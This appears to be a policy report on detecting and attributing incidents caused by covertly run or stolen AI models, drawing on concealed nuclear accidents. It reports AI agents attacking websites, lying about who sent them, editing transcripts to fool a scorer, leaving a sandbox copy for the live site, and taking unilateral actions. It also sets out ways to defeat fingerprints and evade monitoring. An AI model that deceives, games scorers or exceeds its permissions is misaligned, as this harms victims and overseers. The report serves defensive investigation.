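The Centre for International Law's text of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires states to report only radioactive releases that cross or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety. States "may" report other accidents but don't have to. Kyshtym's contamination mostly fell inside the Soviet Union, so the convention might not have required Moscow to tell anyone about it. The convention also has no provision for inspecting a state that stays silent.

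A similar rule for AI could require a state to notify another state when one of its models breaks into the other's systems. The nuclear rule has some force because a government knows that its neighbours may detect a radioactive release even if it doesn't report it. A government running a stolen model would have less reason to expect to be detected.

### The cloud that nobody admitted to

States do not always admit to accidents, as happened in 2017. That October most European countries detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, in the air. The amounts were harmless, but such a widespread cloud implied a large release somewhere. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, said there had been no incidents at its sites (Chemistry World's *Ruthenium-106 is thought to have escaped from a nuclear reprocessing facility*). In December Russian officials suggested that a satellite might have burned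 up in the atmosphere (Inverse's *Radioactive cloud over Europe finally traced to source*).

After a widespread plume of radioactive ruthenium appeared in 2017, about 70 experts pooled more than 1,300 readings from 176 measuring stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. Olivier Masson of France's radiation protection institute led the work. The team's 2019 paper, *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, ruled out a satellite as the source and concluded that the release had probably come from a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly Mayak. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) links the release to a failed attempt to make a radioactive source for a physics experiment. Russian officials still denied responsibility.

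Outsiders therefore identified a likely site and a likely cause in less than two years, but they could not get an admission or inspect the evidence inside the plant. Because the cloud was harmless by the time it reached other countries, Russia could also have argued that the convention did not apply.

| Accident | Official account | Main evidence against it | Time until the facts came out | What followed |
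|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Silence, then denial | Ecology papers, which Medvedev and Oak Ridge pieced together | 19 years to Medvedev's claim, almost 32 to the admission | An argument about the safety of American nuclear waste |
| Windscale, 1957 | A rewritten report | The government's own papers | Days for the fire, 30 years for the full report | Three committees on technical and organisational lessons |
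| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Contaminated meat | Victims' locations and wind records, which Meselson's team combined | 13 years to Yeltsin's statement, 15 to the published study | Compensation for victims' families |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Silence at first | Contamination that Swedish scientists analysed | Days | The notification convention |
| Ruthenium cloud, 2017 | No incident in Russia | Air samples from 29 countries | Almost two years to the study; no admission | No known new rule |

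### Would an AI accident leave evidence this good?

An accident involving a covertly run AI would probably be harder to recognise and trace than a radioactive release. When ruthenium-106 turned up all over Europe, scientists knew at once that somebody had released it, and that only a few kinds of site could have done so. A computer break-in gives the victim no comparable clue that an AI was involved. Nobody can disguise the direction in which the wind carries material, but an operator can route an AI agent's traffic through computers in another country.

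Physical evidence can last a long time. Scientists recovered the genome of the Sverdlovsk anthrax from preserved autopsy specimens decades after the leak, according to Infection Control Today's *TGen-NAU study generates Soviet anthrax pathogen genome*. By contrast, a victim of an AI agent may delete its own network logs after a few months to save space.

A nuclear or biological release is also much easier to recognise as an accident. Once Meselson's team had traced the anthrax to the laboratory, hardly anyone would have suggested that the Soviet army had poisoned its own reservists on purpose. A theft by an intelligence agency's AI agent, like the hypothetical theft from the pump company, would look deliberate.

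Unlike a radioactive cloud, AI agents sometimes leave investigators a written account of what they were doing, as OpenAI's did on the German wiki. Digital evidence can also be quick to find, as it was at Hugging Face. What a victim could learn about the particular model is a harder technical question.

Investigators also relied on evidence that had little to do with radioactivity or germs. Medvedev succeeded because scientists like to publish interesting findings, and because the Soviet censors evidently did not realise how much the papers revealed when read together. Researchers in a secret AI programme could similarly reveal an accident by publishing a remedy for a kind of failure that nobody outside had seen. The Windscale report came out because British law set a date for releasing old government papers. Exiles, bereaved families and former officials helped expose the Soviet accidents,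 and any of them might do the same for a state AI programme. A small group of criminals with a stolen model would leave fewer people who could expose an accident, and probably no archive.

### The accidents we don't know about

These five cases probably make concealment look harder than it is, because nobody can study an accident that remains completely hidden. We know that Kyshtym stayed officially secret for almost 32 years, but not how many comparable secrets have lasted longer. The same problem affects Manifold's list of public AI incidents.

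The Soviet collapse gives a partial check on this, because it opened secret files that contained a great deal outsiders had missed. Rabl reports that 17,245 workers at Mayak received excessive doses of radiation between 1948 and 1958. Most of that harm happened inside the plant, where no foreign instrument could have detected it. The authorities also suppressed news of a 1960 missile explosion on a Soviet launch pad that killed at least 78 people.

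Even the open archives are incomplete. Britain held back some of its Windscale papers in 1988, and PBS Frontline reported that Western inspectors had never been allowed into the Sverdlovsk laboratory.

The known accidents were also unusually serious. They contaminated farms, killed people in a city or set off instruments in other countries. Many AI warning shots would be much smaller, such as an agent that takes over one of its operator's servers and goes no further. The closest historical parallel may be a minor fault inside a secret plant, and most such faults have probably never become public.

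## What could a victim or outside investigator learn about a secretly run model?

An AI agent's break-in leaves records on computers that the operator doesn't control, though instruments across a continent won't detect it. In the invented example, the pump company would have logs of the intrusion, and so might the owner of any server that the agent used on the way. The agent might also leave files or messages. One kind of trace rarely answers all four attribution questions, from whether an AI was responsible to whether its operator intended the act.

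### What logs can show

A web server normally records when each request arrived, which network address it came from and what the visitor asked for. An agent can work faster than a person and adapt better than an ordinary script, so a long run of quick, varied requests suggests an AI. Occasionally the requests also show what the agent's task was.

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, analysed more than 200,000 requests that agents had made to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. They could do this without the department's logs because the agents had fetched the pages through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that had kept a public record. One request contained a crude, unsuccessful attempt to trick the department's database.

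The data on the site matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public Google test of web research. The question asks about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four states. More than 10,000 requests contained a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those used the school year, subject and states the question required. So the agents had probably been asked to look up a statistic, not to hack anything. The tag points to OpenAI, although another operator could have used the same letters.

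That is unusually good evidence of what an operator intended, but it was available only because someone had published the question. The pump company could not recognise the agent's task this way, because an intelligence agency wouldn't publish the questions it sets.

Library and Archives Canada received 899 requests connected with old divorce records, and 13 of those requests contained attempted attacks. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Cable and colleagues were less sure in this case and declined to attribute the attempts to OpenAI with confidence. Business Standard's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website* reports that OpenAI was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials, but if the operator were secret, investigators would have nobody to ask.

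Records held by third parties can still be useful months later. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, September 2026) describes about 30,000 scans, possibly made by agents, on a web security service. The researchers found evidence of agents going back to at least 6 March, but could link only some of the activity to OpenAI. *Incident Investigations*, a list kept by Transluce, the AI oversight lab behind that report, includes an October case in which volunteers could identify neither the model nor the operator. In another case from the same day, volunteers named models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families, possibly because the case involved public benchmark runs.

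The records an investigator needs are sometimes gone. The security company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours investigating OpenAI's agents using only public data. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski et al., 2026) reports that some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible, so the team could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data. A victim may have to rely on the operator to learn what happened. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September about an intrusion on 18 June.

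Victims also need to be able to analyse the evidence they have. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack against it with commercial models, whose safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attempted hack. It then switched to openly published models. A pump company might not have the staff to do the same.

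### Servers and accounts

An agent on the internet usually connects through someone else's computers, and the owner of those computers may have records of who opened the account, how they paid and where they connected from. These records are often the best way to identify the operator. Investigators can generally learn little about the model from them, and nothing about its instructions unless the account also held the agent's files.

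Tracing an attack can also lead investigators to the wrong person. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, relays Hugging Face's finding that its attackers had based themselves on an outside service for running code. Modal, which had no part in the attack, hosted the service. The registered owner of such a base may be another victim, as with the storage account that OpenAI's agents used. Investigators then also need that owner's logs, and perhaps a court order in another country.

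If an intelligence agency ran a stolen model on its own hardware, an outside host would see only the AI agent's connections, not the model itself.

### Decoys

Security researchers also set up decoy systems, or honeypots, which look attractive to attackers but have no legitimate users. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe one they built to find AI agents among ordinary hackers. They placed instructions in the decoy's text that a language model might obey and a simple attack program would ignore. They also measured how quickly each visitor replied, because people usually take longer than models.

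In about three months the decoy recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents, or roughly one per million attempts. A test that wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of ordinary attempts would have raised about 81,000 false alarms along with the eight potential agents. Agents are probably much more common now, but the old figures don't measure the current rate. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's public dashboard, had counted more than 16.6 million interactions by June 2026.

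A decoy can answer the first question, whether an AI is acting, and in 2026 one run by the security company Symantec answered the last question too. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the decoy posed as an AI service left open to the internet. The operators of an attack tool mistook it for a working model they could use for free and sent it their agent's complete instructions.

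The instructions told the model to look for targets, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval, and the instructions described around 74 tools it could use. A day later, a second request arrived from a different address with a script for installing the mining software. The decoy saved both requests but did not run either of them.

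The captured instructions show that a person wanted the attacks. Investigators who had seen only the resulting break-ins might have wondered whether the agent had exceeded its orders. The instructions don't identify the person, because the operators kept changing addresses, or the model, because the tool was designed to use whichever one it found. During the monitoring period the decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from outside, most of them from people looking for exposed services or trying stolen keys.

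This kind of decoy works because the attackers needed someone else's model. A group with stolen weights would send its instructions to its own computers, where Symantec couldn't read them.

### What agents write to one another

The agents on the German wiki left far more readable evidence than most attackers do. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports about 18,000 posts, but the researchers could see only the posts, not the private reasoning behind them.

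The Standard's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* describes how investigators found the agents' other sites by searching for identical strings of data, similar usernames and the same obscure questions, such as one about cancer in Iowa. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites. Willison quotes the original researchers on another method. They asked Kimi, an openly published model, which old forums and wikis would accept posts from an agent like these, and the software behind the German wiki was second on its list of wikis. If different models tend to suggest similar sites, investigators could use a model they have access to to guess where a secret one has been.

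Private transcripts are still much more informative. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) recounts how METR used analysis tools on transcripts to label the motives of individual agents in the Hugging Face attack. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in altering their own transcripts, apparently to fool the automated scorer. METR (2026) estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of AI credits on the investigation, so an outsider who obtained a secret programme's logs might need a large budget to understand them.

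### The agents that wrote to Epoch AI

In October 2026 a victim invited agents to explain themselves. The research company Trajectory Labs was testing whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and repeatedly told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs identified the model behind the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*.

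Epoch noticed the activity and opened a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. It also set up a decoy address that appeared to offer access to data. In three hours, Epoch received 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages. Some of the agents claimed to be real Epoch employees, and others posed as engineers or auditors who needed the benchmark data. Epoch's later investigation found more than 200 attempts to open FrontierMath's evaluation logs and an attempt to trick the website's database.

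Trajectory Labs learned what its agents had done from their transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site. Epoch agreed to take part in further tests from 26 October, in which agents sent another 65,000 requests to the decoy. Trajectory Labs suspended all its misalignment tests on 2 November and admitted that it should have obtained Epoch's consent beforehand and monitored the agents better. Neither organisation confirmed that any private data had leaked.

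News reports differ on the number of agents. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives 80 for the test, while Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* and TecnoAndroid both give about 40 for the first incident. Both figures could be right if only half the agents reached the live site.

Epoch had 487 messages but could not independently confirm which model had written them, so it relied on Trajectory Labs for the name. It could tell that it was dealing with agents and what they wanted, but the messages were poor evidence of who had sent them because many of the agents lied about that. If Trajectory Labs had said nothing, Epoch might reasonably have suspected someone of trying to cheat on FrontierMath. It could hardly have guessed that the problems didn't exist and that the operator was testing the agents' honesty.

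### How model fingerprints work

Epoch's difficulty raises the question of whether investigators can identify a model from its output. A reader who recognises phrases that a model often uses may correctly guess that it wrote a text, but other models can learn the same phrases, and an operator can tell the model to write in a different style. Researchers have developed more rigorous tests.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the same prompts to a commercial service and to a reference copy of the model it was supposed to run, then measured the distance between the two sets of answers. If the distance was larger than two samples from one model would normally produce, they concluded that the service was running something different. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across various alterations to the model.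 They tested 31 services running Meta's Llama models, and 11 produced different answers from Meta's own weights.

This test checks for any difference between two models, including differences caused by further training, so a stolen model might not match the original if the thief had trained it further. Finding no difference wouldn't prove that the models were the same, because the sample might be too small to reveal one.

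Another approach is to pick the most likely model from a list. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) report in *LLMmap* that they could distinguish 42 model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy after as few as eight questions. Somebody must first collect answers from each model, so only the developer could add a stolen, unreleased model to the list.

Both tests require the investigator to question the suspect model. An attacking agent doesn't normally answer its victim's questions, but Epoch's hotline shows that it sometimes will. Epoch's messages would still have been difficult to test without help. A model's output depends heavily on its instructions, and only Trajectory Labs knew them, so an outside investigator couldn't have given the original model the same instructions and compared the results.

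A developer can make its model easier to identify by planting a secret trigger, which is an odd prompt that the model is trained to answer with a particular odd reply. The developer can later send that prompt to a suspect model and check for the reply. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this on 11 models in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* without harming the models' normal behaviour. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) planted 24,576 triggers in one small Llama model, and the triggers persisted after ordinary further training.

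Using several triggers makes a false match much less likely. If an unrelated model had a 1 per cent chance of giving each planted reply by accident, and the accidents were independent, its chance of giving three out of three would be one in a million. With thousands of triggers, the developer can also use a few and keep the rest secret.

These results are less encouraging for a case of theft, because most such experiments test whether a fingerprint survives changes that people make for reasons other than removing it. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) considered an operator who was deliberately avoiding identification, and they report that they completely defeated ten recent schemes while keeping the models useful. The expected reply to a secret trigger would still be strong evidence of theft, but its absence would not rule theft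 out.

An investigator can detect a watermark without putting any questions to the model. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme in which a secret key divides the possible next tokens into a favoured "green" group and the rest, with a new division at every step. The software running the model nudges it towards green tokens, and anyone with the key can later count them. If half of all possible tokens are green at each step, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about seven. A text with 128 would be nearly four standard deviations above the average, which happens by chance roughly once in 20,000 texts.

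However, the software adds this watermark while the model is writing, so the weights don't contain it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained models to produce watermarked text by themselves, but the watermark faded when they trained the models further on normal text. Computer commands are also hard to watermark, because the model often has only one sensible choice for the next token.

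The most robust tests compare the internals of two models. *REEF*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), gives both models the same inputs and compares the patterns of activity inside them. It still recognised a model derived from Llama 2 after further training on about 700 billion tokens. But the investigator needs a running copy of the suspect model and a way to read its internal activity. The test might help police who have seized a server, but by then they probably know who the operator is.

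| Method | Access to the suspect model | Help from the developer | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Must be able to question it, ideally with the same instructions | Needs the original model or its answers | Can make a stolen copy look different |
| Planted trigger | Must be able to send the trigger and see the reply | Needs the secret trigger | Often survives ordinary training |
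| Watermark | Enough of its text | Usually needs the key | Fades if the watermark is in the weights |
| Comparing internal activity | Must be able to run it and look inside | Needs the original model | Survived very long training in one study |

Most of these tests require the developer's help if the model was never public. A developer trying to find a thief would have reason to help, but it might be less willing to confirm that its stolen model had attacked a hospital.

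### How much does a match prove?

Suppose a test correctly identifies a stolen model in 95 per cent of the cases where it is responsible, and falsely reports a match in 1 per cent of the others. Before running the test, the investigators think there is a 1 in 20 chance that the stolen model carried out the attack. In 2,000 cases like this, the model would be responsible for 100, and the test would identify it in 95 of them. It would also falsely report a match in 19 of the other 1,900. Of the 114 matches, 95 would be correct, or about 83 per cent.

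How far investigators can trust a match depends heavily on how likely the model was to be involved before they ran the test. If they had picked the attack almost at random and the chance that the model was behind it was only 1 in 1,000, a match from the same test would be right about 9 per cent of the time. Fingerprints are therefore much more useful when investigators already have another reason to suspect a particular model.

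Further training weakens a negative result more than a positive one. If it reduced the detection rate from 95 to 30 per cent, and the investigators again started with an estimate of 5 per cent, a match would still be right 61 per cent of the time. The absence of a match would only lower their estimate to 3.6 per cent.

A second test would help only if it didn't fail in the same cases as the first. Both might well wrongly indicate theft if someone had distilled a model from the suspect model, because the two models could give similar answers without any weights being stolen.

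Even a certain match identifies only the model, not who is running it. If the model is on sale, the attacker may be a customer. The developer could search its records for the text investigators recovered. Finding nothing would suggest that a copy was running elsewhere, but wouldn't prove it, because some customers use models through other companies or have contracts under which the developer doesn't keep their data. If the model had never lawfully left the developer's systems, a match would be good evidence of a leak or theft.

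### What a provider can see

Investigating misuse is much easier when a criminal or a spy uses a model on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group of Chinese state hackers, which the company calls GTG-1002, used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic says it detected suspicious activity in September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims.

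Anthropic could answer all four questions. It knew that an AI was acting and that the AI was Claude, and it was highly confident about who controlled the accounts. It could also see that the group wanted the attacks. The Blaze's *AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting sophisticated cyberattack* recounts that the operators had told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Humans typically stepped in at four to six important points in each campaign. Anthropic also noticed that Claude had sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret, which no victim would have known.

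Each of the roughly 30 targets could see only the attack on itself. Anthropic could connect the attacks because the group's requests passed through its servers. If the group had been running stolen weights on its own hardware, the victims would have had to find one another and compare logs to connect the attacks, and they might have concluded that human hackers were responsible.

Anthropic published few technical details that others could check, so outsiders had to trust much of its account. A provider can also overlook misuse. Still, nobody outside a secret programme can observe its model's behaviour as well as a provider can observe its own model's.

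### Would a stolen model give itself away?

A model's context will usually contain some information about its instructions and surroundings, so its output could in principle reveal that a thief was running it. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should openly withdraw its help and become "safely passive and non-participatory" if it receives strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights. It should not deceive or sabotage the thief, copy itself elsewhere, or resist being shut down or retrained.

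The constitution also asks Claude, for now, to rule out reporting human wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement enough, and a mistaken accusation could do serious harm. So a stolen Claude that behaved exactly as its developer wished would stop working and tell the thief why, which would be useful, but no one else would learn of it.

No developer seems to have published a convincing test of whether a model would do this after a real theft, and the closest evidence is mixed. In tests described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police when it found serious wrongdoing and its instructions encouraged it to take initiative. But in the break-ins that Anthropic found in July 2026, Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognising that the company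 was real.

A thief also controls what the model sees. GTG-1002 persuaded Claude to help by lying about who the group worked for, and a thief could lie to a stolen model about who was running it. The thief can also change the weights, as people already do with openly published models. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for those altered to stop them refusing requests. Someone who had gone to the trouble of stealing a model would probably try to get around its refusals.

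If a stolen model did write to a newspaper, the editor might not believe it, because anyone can pretend to be an AI agent. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier describes receiving messages from AI agents. A commenter there who claimed to be an AI complained that websites block bots whether or not they identify themselves. A stolen model's message would need to contain something the editor could check, such as a document from the programme or the reply to a trigger that only the developer knew.

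## Would a government that found out tell the public?

Governments can look for a covertly run model in ways that victims and volunteers cannot. They can photograph construction sites from space, track sales of AI chips, recruit informants and intercept communications. A government might therefore learn about a secret programme, or an accident inside it, well before anyone else. It could then warn a company or another government without telling the public.

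### How small can a hidden computing site be?

Large computing sites are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and have to get rid of the heat. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips draw about 130 megawatts. A state might be able to generate that much in secret, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

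*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site would have to be to escape detection through satellites and electricity records. The table summarizes its rough conclusions for sites that nobody has deliberately disguised.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power in megawatts | What an observer might see | Prospects of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 | A very large data centre | Very good |
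| 10,000 | About 10 | Cooling towers or large water chillers on a fairly small building | Good, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | About 1 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much worse |
| 100 | About 0.1 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Poor, as nothing visible sets it apart |

The 10-megawatt threshold is based largely on one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones. But operators can also hide their sites, and the two researchers could not rule out that a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents has gone undiscovered.

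*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that someone could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, although the constant repairs would be extremely difficult. A state could more easily disguise the site as an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff would not attract attention.

Investigators could also use sales records to trace chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also checking the records of companies that supply data centres with other specialised parts. It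 warns that developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many small sites, which would make each site harder to spot.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much AI computing power China could secretly divert under a future agreement with the United States to restrict AI. According to a reader's comment on the group's post *additional research for plan a*, the group sees an 80 per cent chance that the most China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence is between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's total. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both sides act competently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports a matching estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

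No such agreement exists, so governments would probably find less today. The group also says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. But even the bottom of its range would allow a sizeable programme. If 0.1 per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count went missing, that would be about 20,000 chips.

### Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one

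All these estimates are mainly about secret training or development, but a thief already has a trained model and only has to run it. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but for a rough calculation, suppose a stolen model has a trillion weights of one byte each. It would fill 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips could hold it. Even twice as many chips, to leave space for the model's working memory, would take up only about a quarter of the container in the table's last row.

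Running hundreds of agents at once or using a larger model would take more chips. For a model ten times as large, the same calculation gives 250 chips, which is still far below the size satellites can reliably detect. A small group of criminals could plausibly run a stolen model without any government noticing the building.

A state could also run the copy in a known data centre, where satellite images would show the same cooling towers as before. A thief without enough chips could rent them, but the company renting them out would have records of the customer. In November 2026 the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The restriction makes renting harder but doesn't affect chips the thief already owns.

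Finding the site would not reveal an incident. A photograph of the site's cooling towers can't show whose model is running there or whether an agent has disobeyed its instructions. To learn of an incident, a government would need an informant, an intercepted message or access to the programme's network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and communications surveillance among the ways to find secret AI work.

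In the invented example, an agency's AI agent broke into a pump company. A foreign intelligence service that had hacked the agency's network might read the agent's log before the agency's own staff did. A service that could intercept only the traffic between the agent and the pump company would see the break-in but have to guess what orders the agent had been given. Intelligence services can also misread what they find, as the CIA did when it heard about Kyshtym.

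The American think tank IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without another country's cooperation. That suggests existing methods are incomplete, although outsiders can't know what the agencies already do in secret.

### Why would a government publish?

Suppose American intelligence finds out about the pump break-in and knows that nobody ordered it. Publishing the agent's methods could help other companies check whether the same thing has happened to them, and could also bring in evidence. In August 2026 US agencies published a warning about QTFY, a hacking group linked to China. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a notice from the American Hospital Association, asks anyone with relevant information to contact the FBI.

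The notice lists the details requested from victims: the date, time and place of the incident, the type of activity and equipment, and the number of people affected. The list doesn't include whether an AI seemed to be acting by itself. A victim who noticed signs of this could still mention them, but most victims would have no reason to look.

A government that wants to punish the operator also has a reason to name it. A proposal published in Just Security would use several existing legal powers, in escalating steps, against Chinese companies that copy American models. These include the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. Putting a company on this public list identifies it, but the government doesn't have to explain everything it knows.

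Naming the operator might also discourage others, but this is uncertain. The White House promised in the spring of 2026 to act against copying, but Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that its plan would worry Chinese laboratories. An intelligence agency that had already stolen a model would presumably be even harder to embarrass.

### Why would it keep quiet?

The most obvious reason for a government to stay silent is to protect its source. If American intelligence had learned of the accident from the agency's own files, publishing the news would reveal that someone had been reading them. The agency could then cut off the access or arrest an informant, and the Americans would lose their source on the programme just after learning that it was dangerous.

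The information may also be more useful if kept secret. The American government could keep watching to see whether the agency lost control again. It could tell its own laboratories how to avoid the same mistake, or use the incident as leverage in private talks. This could make American models safer or give the government an advantage over its rival, but everyone else would remain unaware of the danger.

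A government might also stay silent to avoid embarrassment. If the model came from an American company, announcing the accident would reveal that the company had lost the model's weights, and perhaps that the government had failed to protect them. Officials might fear causing alarm when they had no way to switch the copy off. And if the government ran a similar secret programme, it might not want people asking whether its own models had ever done the same.

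Something like this may already have happened with an ordinary theft. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report by researchers who had spoken to national security officials and data centre operators. They learned that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading US technology company's AI data centre, but they did not name the company. TIME's account does not suggest that the stolen material included a model's weights. Still, some people in government or industry knew of the theft, and the public heard about it second-hand and without the most important details.

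A government could disclose only part of what it knew. It could warn the pump industry about a new hacking method without saying how it knew, who was responsible or whether the agent had exceeded its orders. The industry could defend itself just as well, but the public would hear only about another cyberattack. Evidence of the operator's intentions would probably be the hardest to release, because it would usually come from inside the programme.

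### What the United States published about Chinese distillation

The advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models is a good example of what governments are willing to release. The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued it on 8 September 2026. It is marked TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may share it, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice to water utilities.

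The agencies named the companies and described their methods. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies said the activity dated back to 2024 and the companies had extracted billions of tokens. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the advisory as the US government's most detailed public account of the subject. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models.

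They were more guarded about the Chinese government, saying only that it was likely aware of the campaigns. A judgement like that might rest on an intercepted conversation, or on the assumption that officials could hardly have missed something so large. Intelligence agencies don't usually tell the public which, because the answer could expose a source.

This was also an easy case to publish. Distilling an American company's model leaves records with that company, and Anthropic had already made public accusations, so the agencies could present much of the case without revealing secret methods. An accident with stolen weights inside a foreign agency would leave no such records with an American company.

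Public disclosure still took time. The activity had begun by 2024, and in the spring of 2026 the White House accused China of industrial-scale copying. At that point it promised to alert American AI companies to the threat, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Private briefings would have been enough to keep that promise, but the September advisory gave the public a list of names.

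Once the advisory was public, it was added to an international register of AI incidents and hazards, as OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026) shows. Researchers who study such registers would never see an incident that a government described only in a classified briefing. But this advisory was a convenient one for a government to publish, because it accuses a rival of deliberate copying rather than warning that anyone lost control of a model.

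### Must a developer report that its weights were stolen?

The first sign of a covert copy might come from the company that lost it. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena point out that the three laws define the term identically, with four categories. Three of these apply only if harm has occurred, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

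The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show that the risk of a catastrophe is materially higher.

Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the Hugging Face intrusion met all these conditions. It arguably met the condition that the test not be designed to provoke deception, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. They were less sure that the agents had been deceptive, because it was not yet clear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The later investigation found much stronger evidence of deception, including agents falsifying records and planning to fool the scorer. But the intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so a company could still argue that it did not show a materially higher risk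 of catastrophe.

Weight theft would be even less likely to qualify. If human hackers copied the files, the model would not have deceived anyone, so the fourth category would not apply. The other three would apply only after the theft had led to serious harm. Under this definition, a developer could have its best model stolen and have no duty to report the theft. Arnold and Llerena want the law to cover model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt.

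Waiting for harm is a particularly bad rule when a stolen model is run covertly, because the developer might not know that its model had injured anyone. Investigators who hadn't heard about the theft would have little reason to ask the developer for help.

An early public report would help the pump company's investigators. If they knew that a particular model had been stolen in March, they would know which developer to ask for fingerprints. They could also trust a match more, because they would already have had a reason to suspect that model. The report would only have to name the model and the approximate date of the theft, not explain how the thieves got in. A few weeks' delay might be justified if the police were about to catch the thieves.

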